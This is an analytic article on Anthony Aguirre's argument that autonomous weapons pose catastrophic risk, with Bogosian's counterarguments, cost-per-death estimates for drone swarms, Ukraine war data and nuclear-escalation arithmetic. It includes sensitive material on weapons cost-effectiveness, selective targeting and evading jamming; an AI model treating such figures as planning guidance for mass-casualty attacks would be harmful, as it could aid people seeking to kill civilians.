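# Anthony Aguirre's case that autonomous weapons are a catastrophic risk, and the replies to it

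## The essay and the positions in the dispute

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Automatic missile defences on warships fit this definition, and land mines do too if it is read literally. Specialists abbreviate the term as AWS, or as LAWS when they mean lethal systems. Governments discuss these weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Several campaign groups want a new treaty banning at least some of these weapons.

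In November 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which argues for a ban because of those risks rather than on the usual moral and humanitarian grounds. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on a global scale, and existential risk means the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Aguirre posted the essay on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good), and on LessWrong, a site where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Readers on both sites disputed his claims, and he replied to many of their objections.

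### Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre, who writes on the EA Forum as aaguirre, describes himself there as a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, the Foundational Questions Institute and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He wrote the essay on behalf of himself and FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

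The campaign had begun five years earlier, in July 2015, when FLI released an open letter against a military AI arms race. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". One of its organisers soon reported in The Conversation that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it (*We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*). FLI later added a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons.

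Its best-known product is *Slaughterbots*, a short film from late 2017. As the Guardian's *'Machines set loose to slaughter'* (2020) describes it, two men open the back of a van in a field and a swarm of quadcopters flies out. The drones enter a college classroom through windows and vents and attack the students. The film gave its name to the kind of weapon it depicts, a small, cheap drone that finds and kills a person by itself. Aguirre told a critic that FLI had meant the film to be speculative and to raise awareness, and compared it with *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war.

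Aguirre wrote the essay because he had a "strong impression" that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of the subject, although he had not seen anyone set out the doubts in detail or in writing. A commenter then pointed him to two sceptical posts on the EA Forum by Kyle Bogosian, who writes there as kbog. Aguirre typed a long answer to one of them, lost it when the site asked him to log in, and posted only a short list of differences. He wrote that FLI put more weight on the potential for mass destruction and on escalation into war between great powers, and that it saw stigma as a necessary step towards a treaty. Aguirre had therefore not read Bogosian's case when he wrote the essay, and their direct exchange is in the comments below it.

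### Which weapons, and what to do about them

Aguirre complains that people conflate very different things under one name. He limits the essay to systems that combine some form of AI with physical armaments. This excludes cyberweapons, which he considers important but separate, and military AI that only helps people plan or identify targets. He sorts the remaining systems by what they target.

Aguirre worries most about lethal anti-personnel weapons, which attack and kill people. He sets non-lethal ones aside, with some unease. A machine that need not defend itself has the advantage that it can absorb damage while subduing someone. But very effective machines might also let an authoritarian government subdue its population cheaply. Making a non-lethal system lethal could also take little work, since the same software would run on different hardware.

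Aguirre uses "force-on-force" for weapons that attack military hardware. Those aimed at crewed vehicles and installations concern him less, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate and the damage falls on an opposing military. A reader objected that a weapon that can hit a military vehicle can also hit a civilian one. Aguirre replied that people can fire antitank weapons at civilians but mostly use them against tanks. His reply is more convincing for heavy weapons than for light ones, because he had already allowed in a footnote to the essay that users might quickly repurpose small lethal drones for different kinds of target, and that many drones could combine against a large one.

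Other force-on-force weapons attack autonomous weapons. Automated anti-missile systems already do this, and Aguirre knows of no one who wants to ban automated defences on ships. But a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to destroy the other. He also doubts that wars between robots would be an improvement, for reasons he gives in his argument about escalation.

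Aguirre wants an international agreement and thinks lesser measures are unlikely to achieve much. The agreement would prohibit some well-defined classes of weapon outright, as existing agreements do for biological weapons and blinding lasers. Slaughterbots are his first candidate for prohibition, because they offer great potential for abuse and, in his view, little real military advantage to major powers. Defensive systems that target missiles or other uncrewed objects should mostly stay legal, as should systems that do not injure anyone. States would negotiate over the weapons in between. They would also agree rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control for whatever remained legal. On these rules, he points to draft recommendations that technical experts with widely differing views had produced together. He also hopes that militaries would invest in defences, including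 against the prohibited weapons, because he does not expect a ban to hold perfectly.

Aguirre does not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons, which he told Bogosian was very unlikely and "not really what anyone is calling for". He also does not ask any country to disarm alone. He dismisses the objection that states that ignored a ban would win, saying it is aimed at a position no serious person holds.

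### The three claims and the moral objection

Aguirre's case rests on three claims about what these weapons would do to the world:

- Some lethal anti-personnel weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons through which one person can cause many deaths with very little supporting organisation, and they could match a nuclear strike on a city in cost per death.
- Autonomous weapons make it more likely that wars start or escalate, including to nuclear war, and even a small increase in that probability would cost more lives in expectation than the weapons could save by replacing soldiers.
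- Governing these weapons would be practice, and a precedent, for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work.

In reply to a comment, Aguirre wrote that he expected the risk of global catastrophe to come mainly through escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term and unless the weapons could replicate themselves. By that ranking, his claim about mass destruction is chiefly about disasters on the scale of a destroyed city and what they might set off.

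The essay also makes a moral argument. Aguirre calls it "a deep moral error" to delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life. He asks who is at fault when a weapon programmed to obey the laws of war breaks them, and what such a weapon should do with an illegal order. A weapon that can refuse orders may resist its commanders, while one that cannot removes an obstacle to atrocities, because it replaces soldiers who could have refused. But he adds that these concerns are not the most important ones in terms of expected utility, and when Bogosian challenged them, he answered that nobody needs to settle them to judge whether limits on the weapons matter. A reader who rejects the moral argument can still accept all three claims.

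Bogosian and Aguirre did clash on one point, the burden of proof. Bogosian argued that a dilemma in designing a weapon is no reason not to build it, and that Aguirre had to show why its makers would resolve the dilemma worse than soldiers do now. Aguirre replied that anyone who creates a new system for killing people must show that it complies with international law.

### Bogosian's case for the weapons

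Bogosian wrote his first post in 2017, after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts had asked the UN for a ban. He drew on his service in a field artillery unit to dispute the idea that killing by machine is uniquely impersonal. In artillery, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew carries out the request, without any one person deliberating about whether the killing is right. When innocent people die, the blame often goes to a commander with bad procedures, and he thought an engineer could be blamed in the same way. He also saw a benefit for AI safety. Militaries would have to test their systems under scrutiny from ethics panels and international watchdogs, and the resulting standards could spread to other uses of AI. He disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, but said he had formed his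 opinions before then.

In a longer post in 2019, Bogosian reached three conclusions. The first was that autonomous weapons are more likely to be good than bad, though he thought there was enough uncertainty to justify a neutral view, and that campaigning against them is therefore not worth the effort. The second was that anyone who still opposes them should work directly for an international treaty and avoid stirring up general hostility to them in Western culture. The third was that people who worry about AI weapons should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas, and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

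The first conclusion rests on simple arithmetic. If civilians are half of those who die in wars, armies without soldiers would halve the deaths per war, and wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If civilians are three quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third in the frequency of wars would be enough. Bogosian thought both increases unlikely. His figures for the civilian share of deaths in recent wars range from 0.3% in the Falklands War to more than 70% in Kosovo, so the 50% is a rough assumption. The calculation also assumes that machines would kill about as many civilians per war as soldiers do, and it leaves out the rare war that turns nuclear, to which Aguirre gives nearly all the weight. After their exchange, Bogosian accepted that the nuclear risk mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had counted, but he still thought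 Aguirre overstated the likely increase.

Bogosian objected to stigmatizing autonomous weapons before a treaty exists. He observed that the debate takes place mostly in the United States and some other liberal democracies, and argued that turning the public there against the weapons would amount to giving them up unilaterally and would weaken those countries' military position. Aguirre called this "a very strange argument" because a state must be willing in principle to forgo a weapon before it can agree with others to do so. Bogosian conceded this point but still objected to telling states to abstain before there was an agreement, since a state that has already renounced a weapon cannot use the threat of building it to get others to negotiate. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and is narrower than their opening statements suggest.

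Aguirre gives little attention to Bogosian's third conclusion. Bogosian pointed to Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia, where rulers had recently fallen in part because soldiers or police turned against them. Machines built to obey the leader would never do that. He thought the overall effect on revolutions was unclear, partly because crushing a revolt with machines might provoke more resistance and partly because some revolts make a country worse. But he saw a real, if small, chance of severe autocracy, and for now favoured a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. Aguirre notes that the weapons could help states use violence against their citizens, but leaves open whether this would make those states more or less stable.

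### Doubts about a treaty, and other dangers

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who commented on the LessWrong version, had doubts about regulating the weapons but did not defend them. Pace expected that a treaty would improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of AGI, and he feared that it would use up goodwill needed for later rules. Habryka thinks most regulation does more harm than good. He disliked FLI's viral videos and wanted it to show that a specific proposal would work before campaigning for one. Still, he found some of the essay's arguments compelling and said he was open to supporting regulation in this area.

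Another LessWrong reader welcomed the campaign but thought it could only delay autonomous weapons, because universities, agricultural drone companies and Amazon were developing the same navigation software as the arms makers.

Some readers accepted most of the argument but thought the main danger lay elsewhere. One EA Forum reader thought lasting global totalitarianism might be about as likely as some of the existential catastrophes people usually fear. If autonomous weapons let autocrats survive without popular support, this reader wrote, that could be among the weapons' most troubling consequences. This view is close to Bogosian's third conclusion, though the reader was far more sympathetic to Aguirre than Bogosian was. The reader also saw that the point might weaken the case for the campaign, since someone who accepts it may have stronger reasons to work on surveillance or global governance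 than on weapons.

Some people also think the whole subject distracts from more advanced AI. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin reports that some people made this objection to a video about a killer drone because they thought the real risk was AI that improves itself without limit. Turchin turns both sides' arguments into conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk. One condition is that AGI arrives late relative to narrower AI and to manufacturing. By this reasoning, the faster general AI advances, the less time there is for swarms of weapons to become the larger threat.

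### How readers received the essay

The essay scored well on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* topic page, which files the subject under existential risk, lists it with 101 points (a score based on readers' votes) and 31 comments, and lists Bogosian's 2019 post with 69 points. LessWrong's *Autonomous Weapons* page lists Aguirre's essay with 60 points and 20 comments. Readers upvote posts they find useful as well as posts that convince them, and several of the people who thanked Aguirre went on to disagree with him.

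The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, gave the essay second place and $300 in its prize for November 2020. Aaron Gertler, one of the five judges, explained his own view in the announcement, *EA Forum Prize* (Gertler, 2021). He counted himself among the sceptics Aguirre had described, and wrote that the essay had left him thinking about autonomous weapons "very differently" but had not fully persuaded him. He praised its use of the history of weapons and Aguirre's readiness to answer comments. The two passages he singled out both come from the argument about arms races and the governance of AGI, and neither concerns mass killing or the risk of nuclear war.

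## Whether cheap autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale

In his essay, Aguirre observes that deaths from guns, tanks and aircraft rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, so these weapons can kill enormous numbers only when many people operate them. Nuclear bombs are an exception, and he argues that slaughterbots would be another, because one person could release a hundred thousand of them. He therefore counts slaughterbots as weapons of mass destruction.

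Aguirre uses his own definition of a weapon of mass destruction, and in a footnote he rejects three other tests. He rejects destruction of property because chemical and biological weapons leave buildings standing. He rejects indiscriminate killing because a germ that attacked only people with certain genetic markers would still count and might be more worrying. He thinks the third test, whether a weapon offends human sensibilities, is too murky to use. His own test is reasonable, but it sorts weapons by how few people they need and sets no minimum death toll beyond "many". Whether slaughterbots could kill a city's worth of people depends on their cost, the defences against them and who can build them.

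### The cost of each death

Aguirre supposes that mass production could bring the price of a slaughterbot down to $100. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two, or $200, and he doubles this to cover delivery. That makes $400 a death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths. In general, the cost per death is 2*c*/*p*, where *c* is the price of one drone and *p* is the share of drones that succeed.

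All three inputs are assumptions. The $100 price relies on near-future technology, and the success rate and the doubling are allowances for failure and transport. If 5% of the drones succeed instead of 50%, the cost rises tenfold. The price could also be higher. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* puts the small attack drones that Ukraine flies at the front at about $400 each.

| Price per drone | Share that succeed | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Drones needed |
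|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% | $400 | $40 million | 200,000 |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | $400 million | 2 million |
| $400 | 50% | $1,600 | $160 million | 200,000 |
| $400 | 5% | $16,000 | $1.6 billion | 2 million |

Aguirre compares his $40 million swarm with a nuclear strike. He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people, and says that a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars once a state has spent billions on development. On his figures, the two weapons cost the same per death if a warhead costs $80 million. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke checked the comparison in a 2022 chapter, *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, and found lower nuclear prices of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three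 warheads. They concluded that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. With a 5% success rate, swarms would be much less cost-effective. Aguirre's case is stronger on development costs, because a state with no nuclear weapons must pay for a whole nuclear programme, which costs far more than even $400 million.

The war in Ukraine has since provided real cost figures. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in March 2026 that each Russian soldier killed cost $878 in matériel, according to Mazurenko's *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026). In June he gave an average of $918 for the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). Officers from two other Ukrainian units put the cost at up to $5,000 in dev.ua's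 *It costs up to $5,000 to kill one Russian infantryman*, and said they needed to get it down to $100. At $400 a drone, $900 buys about two drones per soldier killed and $5,000 buys about twelve, which would mean success rates of roughly 45% and 8%. This is a crude inference, since some drones drop their munitions and return, but it puts Aguirre's 50% at the optimistic end of the war's results.

Brovdi's figures probably understate the cost of killing a soldier, because they cover matériel but not wages or training, and because the reports seem to mix up soldiers killed with soldiers hit. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports a cost of $882 per confirmed strike on personnel and 10,581 Russian soldiers struck in April 2026. Charter97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026) reports that the same force killed more than 50,900 in the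 first five months of the year, almost the same monthly rate.

The cost seems to be falling, as Aguirre expected. *Scaling to autonomous war drones* puts it at about $1,650 per soldier in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. If that trend continued, the cost would be $270 to $400 by 2030, close to Aguirre's figure, but the article calls this scenario aggressive because the other side will adapt.

### Whether the killing still needs many people

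Drones in Ukraine already cause casualties on the scale whose cost Aguirre estimated. They hit nearly 100,000 Russian troops in the last three months of 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that drones killed or severely wounded about 34,000 in March 2026, or 96% of Russian losses that month, and that artillery and everything else accounted for the other 1,363 (Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high numbers, but the UK Ministry of Defence estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or gravely injured in 2025, or about 35,000 a month from all causes (Forces News' *Drone kills*). That makes Zelenskyy's total plausible, though the drones' share of it is harder to check.

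However, people fly most of these drones, and under Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction that matters more than the death toll. The Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5% of Ukraine's military and caused about a third of Russian losses over a year, according to Brovdi's figures in RBC-Ukraine's report. Brovdi now wants to raise their share of the military to 5% so they can destroy more targets. Each operator kills far more people than an infantryman does, but killing more still takes more operators. So far the war supports Aguirre's claim that these weapons are cheap, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can kill more people without more operators, which is what would make them weapons of mass destruction by his definition.

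On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to carry drones deep into Russia, where the drones struck military aircraft at their bases. The attack looked a little like the film, with many small drones appearing suddenly far behind the front. But according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*, a skilled operator controlled each of the 117 drones. They were also aimed at military hardware, a kind of target that concerns Aguirre less.

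Autonomy is spreading in narrower forms. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for about $50 that guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight, and by early 2026 more than 30 military formations had it. A person still picks the target, so such a drone is not a fully autonomous weapon, but the module's low price suggests that removing the person would add little to the cost of a drone. Russia is also moving from remotely piloted drones towards fully autonomous ones, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

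Bogosian objected in 2020 that, three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested to him that they were "not so easy or useful". Aguirre directed him to a report by the peace organisation PAX, particularly its account of the Turkish Kargu drones. Maas and colleagues recount that a few months later, a UN report suggested that a Kargu-2 had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. They add that drones capable of full autonomy had reportedly flown in Ukraine by 2022, but that it was hard to find out whether anyone had used them autonomously. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person chose a drone's target.

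### Why people might use them

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Aguirre thinks attackers would show less restraint with autonomous weapons. One reason is that these weapons can discriminate between targets. He grants that this could be a great advantage, because a responsible user could attack only soldiers, or only the leaders of a rogue group, and spare children and the wounded. But the same ability would let a killer select people by ethnicity, language, clothing or individual identity, which he thinks would help to weaken the moral qualms that discourage mass killing. The weapons would also leave territory intact and quickly habitable, which makes them more useful than nuclear weapons to anyone who wants to seize it. In the comments he adds that victims would have more trouble identifying their attacker, and that the attacker would face less physical and financial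 risk.

Bogosian doubted most of this. He thought that states go to war over national interests, and that the history of armed conflict does not show them becoming much more willing to fight as their weapons become more precise. If greater precision did have that effect, he expected the direct reduction in harm to outweigh it. He also asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks, and whether autonomy would change that. His point about national interests applies better to wars between states than to a government or militia that already wants to kill a particular group but lacks the means or enough willing killers.

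Assassination and terrorism need a separate argument because a few deaths can have very large consequences. Aguirre lists four obstacles that usually stop one person from killing another: technical difficulty, fear of being caught, physical danger and moral aversion. A programmable weapon lowers or removes all of them. He expects more assassinations and terror attacks as a result, and dramatically more if these obstacles are what keep the number down today. He puts the economic cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the trillions of dollars, on top of the surveillance and conflict that followed.

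Remote control has already weakened some of these obstacles. In the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, described by Maas and colleagues, a human chose the target and fired the gun from more than 1,000 miles away, while AI corrected for the signal delay. Drone operators in Ukraine still face some risk, but clearly much less than infantry. Brovdi claims 400 Russian losses for each of his own soldiers. The Australian Army Research Centre's general description of drones as killing "at no risk to the operator" is too strong for Ukraine.

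Moral aversion to killing seems to persist at a distance more than the other obstacles do. In *You try not to look at the face* (Terajima, 2026), Dmytro Havinskyi, who hunted Russian soldiers with small drones until 2023, says he had a rule never to look at a soldier's face before the kill, because it could stay with him. A pilot using a camera has to watch the person he is about to kill, but the user of an autonomous weapon would not. The step from remote control to autonomy could therefore do more to weaken moral aversion than the earlier step from rifle to drone.

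### Attack and defence

Bogosian's main reply was that a swarm would kill far fewer people than the arithmetic implies. Cheap drones cannot fly far, and an attack spreading across a city would give people time to notice it and warn each other. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and they would only have to wait until the drones ran out of energy. If the threat became serious, cities could add physical protection and defensive drones. He acknowledged that drones would improve, but expected defences to improve too.

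Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He wrote that it assumed attackers would develop only limited capabilities while defenders would be willing and able to protect every soft target, and that it considered only drones. Even if the defences worked, he added, they would cost money and people would live with fear. Bogosian answered that many of his constraints required no preparation, and asked which autonomous weapons other than drones Aguirre had in mind. The question was fair, because Aguirre's cost estimate covers only drones.

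Evidence from Ukraine supports each of them in part. According to a Euromaidan Press article, Russian defences defeated about half of the 117 drones in the June 2025 attack, mainly by jamming the radio links to their operators. This supports Bogosian's case, but the article uses it to argue that AI will change everything, since an autonomous drone needs no link. Some drones already avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Forces News reports that a Ukrainian channel has shown what it claimed was one with a 50-kilometre spool. Bogosian had put the longest range of consumer drones at one to eight kilometres, so distance is now a much weaker limit than he described, though these drones still need a pilot.

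Defending can also cost more than attacking. According to Defence Blog, the fixed-wing interceptor drones that Ukraine's air force has begun to use cost about $5,000 each. However, an air force buys them mostly to stop drones much larger than the $400 kind. Russia launched more one-way attack drones at Ukraine between September and December 2024 than in the previous 23 months combined, and CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* concluded that Ukraine would need a steady supply of cheap countermeasures.

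People near the front have adapted much as Bogosian predicted, though with much of the hardship Aguirre predicted. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian serviceman who said in July 2025 that Russian drones had forced soldiers near Pokrovsk to bring up supplies on foot. It also cites data from one unnamed medical facility in the area, where small drones on the highways had caused 70% of the injuries to soldiers and civilians. Those people were outdoors and within reach of an army that attacked every day. In a surprise attack on a distant city, people would have less protection and less practice, but most of them would be inside. Nobody has evidence from such an attack, and a success rate measured on soldiers at the front could be too high or too low for it.

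### Who could build them

Bogosian thought that ordering hundreds of thousands of killing machines was too large an industrial undertaking for any non-state group, and that it was unrealistic to expect a military to build such weapons and then lose them to terrorists. Aguirre largely accepted the first point, and wrote that the far greater risk of attacks with more than 1,000 casualties came from smaller states that make or buy the weapons. He disagreed with the second point. He argued that arms makers as well as armies would sell the weapons, since China and Turkey already exported drones to many conflict regions, and that states do lose control of weapons. He mentioned transfers from Syria to Hezbollah, and the close calls that came to light under the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War.

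The industrial obstacle has shrunk since then, at least for states. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 estimate by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. In December 2025, Ukrainian drones hit 106,859 targets, according to UNITED24 Media. Brovdi said in August 2026 that manufacturers could make all the drones he needed and that slow payments from allies were holding him back (Arhirova (2026), in *Crimea strikes could rise sevenfold if Western funds came faster*). Ukraine also relies less on Chinese components. Nearly all its drones used them in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38%, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. However, Ukraine did this under invasion and with foreign money, so its output is a poor guide to what a small state could build quietly.

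Non-state groups have used drones cheaply and effectively, but on nothing like the scale needed to kill 100,000 people. Turchin cites an attack on a Russian base in Syria by 31 homemade drones, which cost perhaps $200 each and did millions of dollars of damage. Groups in the Yemen conflict have hit oil pipelines and airports with drones.

The LessWrong reader who thought the campaign could only delay autonomous weapons argued that a ban works best when a high technological barrier separates the banned weapon from what is legal. Civilian work on navigation software was removing that barrier, and the drone's other parts presented none, so the reader expected at least organised crime groups to get such weapons sooner or later. Aguirre agreed that keeping them from determined people forever would be difficult, and probably more difficult than with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But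 he saw a huge difference between what amateurs can build and what an open arms race between major militaries would produce. He argued that no amateur would create a weapon of mass destruction out of drones, and he hoped that national defences could keep up with smaller efforts.

Russia's experience suggests that amateur development and mass production are less separate than Aguirre implied. CSIS describes a recurring pattern in which civilian engineers and volunteers experiment at "garage" level, and the state then finances, standardises and mass-produces whatever works in battle. Aguirre's distinction still holds for quantity, because the state produces the large numbers of weapons that mass killing requires. A ban could therefore help by preventing mass production, even if it could not keep the knowledge from spreading.

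### From a city to a global catastrophe

A weapon that killed 100,000 people would be terrible without being a danger to humanity as a whole. For drone swarms to become a global catastrophic risk, Turchin set three conditions in 2018 besides the late arrival of AGI:

- Drones become extremely cheap, with prices below $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the means of attack.
- Military policy around the world favours swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

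Turchin derives the price condition by assuming that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon. With a world population of around 10 billion, that allows $10 per person, even if no drone fails. Ukraine's $400 drones cost forty times that much, and four hundred times the stricter limit of $1. Turchin puts the chance that swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1%, since this would require AGI to arrive late, huge stockpiles of drones and an accidental order to attack everyone. He considers it much more likely that drones would add to the destruction in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

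Maas and colleagues set a lower threshold for a global catastrophe, at least one million deaths across several regions within a few years, and still judged that swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future. By Aguirre's figures, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, not counting the added difficulty of attacking several regions. Maas and colleagues relied partly on limits to drone production that now look much too low. Their other main reason has held up better. States that could build such a swarm mostly have weapons that are at least as destructive, and would probably add drones to those weapons rather than replace them. They left some cases open for further research, including the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or repression within a country, where the selective killing that Aguirre describes would matter most.

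They saw significantly greater potential for global catastrophe in the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons, where the destructive capacity already exists and AI could make escalation more likely. They cite an estimate that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, almost three thousand times the toll in Aguirre's example.

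## Whether autonomous weapons make a great war more likely

Aguirre grants in his essay that nuclear weapons have arguably made large wars less likely, but he expects autonomous weapons to do the opposite. In the LessWrong comments, he added that a full-scale war would be "very likely to then go nuclear".

### Three routes to war

Autonomous weapons could make a great war more likely by lowering the threshold for using force. The United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries, and Aguirre thinks weapons that harm fewer bystanders would reduce that reluctance further. They would also let other states make such strikes for the first time. A ban might not prevent this. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that small, remotely piloted drones would give the United States most of the same advantages, except in the rare cases where an enemy can block the signal.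 The war in Ukraine has since shown that jamming is common, so autonomy probably adds more than he assumed.

Autonomous weapons could also make a great war more likely by upsetting the balance of military power. The major powers owe their lead to decades of technology, training and equipment, and a weapon that improves as quickly as software could erase much of that lead. If the weapon also favours the attacker, even a country that stays ahead may be unable to protect itself. Aguirre's example is Israel, which has a reason to replace soldiers with machines because its population is small, but whose adversaries could build the same machines.

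Aguirre does not explain how a shift in power would lead to war. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, described one way it could in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, because it could not afford to compete directly. A state in that position has fewer options between losing a battle and threatening nuclear war. Laird underestimated Russia's interest in drones, which it now mass-produces, but his reasoning could still apply to any nuclear power that falls behind.

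Accidental war worries Aguirre most, and he gives it his most detailed argument.

### How commanders could lose control

A commander wants to know what an autonomous weapon will attack and under what conditions. The weapon's behavior is hard to guarantee even against human opponents, because war will put it in situations that its training data did not cover.

Predictability also becomes a weakness against other autonomous weapons, because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Designers therefore have a reason to replace simple rules with more freedom to improvise, and to speed up the weapon's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Their rivals do the same, and the machines then react to one another in ways that nobody can foresee and too fast for anyone to intervene. Waiting for human approval would prevent some accidents but put the side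 that waited at a disadvantage.

On LessWrong, Aguirre asked whether a system could be both predictable to its owner and impossible for an adversary to exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded the site, replied that security depends on understandable behaviour. He gave the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security problem, because a crash means they were wrong about how the system works. Randomness helps only within narrow, well-understood limits. For example, a computer can randomise its private keys and the locations of data in memory without randomising its code.

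Another user objected that crashes are this alarming mainly in software written in the C programming language. Someone else answered that in any safety-critical system, behaviour its makers thought impossible is a serious risk. Neither comment undermines Yudkowsky's distinction between randomising details and randomising the rules.

By the same logic, a drone could vary its flight path at random while following fixed rules about what it may attack and when it must stop. That would ease Aguirre's dilemma without removing it. An enemy could still exploit a fixed rule, for instance by sheltering beside something the drone may not hit. The pressure for speed would remain, and two systems that their makers understand could still interact in ways that neither maker expected. Aguirre identifies a real trade-off but goes too far when he writes that it seems to lead inevitably to a loss of control.

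### What a small rise in the risk would cost

Aguirre estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, and he cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one between global powers over the next few decades. He supposes that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. The expected number of additional deaths then ranges from 500,000 (0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion) to 140 million (0.1 × 0.2 × 7 billion), which he rounds to 150 million.

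He also gives a general formula for replacing soldiers with machines in a war. It uses four quantities:

- *N* is the number of soldiers who would die, on average, if people fought the war.
- *M* is the number of people who would die in a nuclear war.
- *P*ₙ is the probability that this war, or a related one, turns nuclear if people fight it.
- *P*ᵧ is the same probability if autonomous weapons fight it.

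Expected deaths are *N* + *P*ₙ*M* with soldiers and *P*ᵧ*M* with machines. The extra deaths from using machines are therefore:

(*P*ᵧ − *P*ₙ)*M* − *N*

Aguirre originally wrote (*P*ᵧ − *P*ₙ)(*M* − *N*), and an EA Forum reader corrected him. In the mistaken version, any increase in the probability of nuclear war makes the exchange bad, however many soldiers it saves. In the correct version, machines save lives overall as long as the increase is smaller than *N*/*M*. That limit is still very low. If a war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war 4 billion people, the machines must raise the probability of nuclear war by less than 1 in 80,000.

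Bogosian estimated the benefit across all wars. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The table shows how large a relative rise in the risk of nuclear war would cancel that benefit. Because Aguirre's ranges are wide, the table includes two middle cases, one using the geometric mean of each range and one using Bogosian's suggested averages.

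| Inputs | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in that war | Expected deaths from a 10% relative rise | Relative rise that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| Geometric mean | 3.2% | 2.6 billion | about 8 million | 0.8% |
| Bogosian's averages | 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| Highest | 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

With the lowest inputs, automation would save slightly more lives than Aguirre's 10% rise would take. With Bogosian's averages, the benefit disappears if the chance of nuclear war rises from 10% to about 10.02%. Bogosian accepted that a 10% rise would outweigh his 650,000 lives, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic. He also pointed out that machines could save many soldiers in a large conventional war, and that even a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities.

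The same arithmetic would favour autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war less likely. On Bogosian's averages, a relative fall of 0.16% in that risk would save another 650,000 lives. The calculation shows that the effect on nuclear war matters far more than the soldiers saved, but it assumes that autonomous weapons increase the risk. Nobody can measure such a small change in a probability that experts put anywhere between 0.5% and 20%, so the case has to depend on arguments about how wars start and grow.

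### Whether more clashes would mean more deaths

Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons would make large wars more likely. He thought a clash was less likely to escalate if fewer people died at the start, because a state can accept money for lost machines but not for lost soldiers. He also thought the weapons' fast reactions could deter a surprise attack, since an attacker could no longer count on a slow human response.

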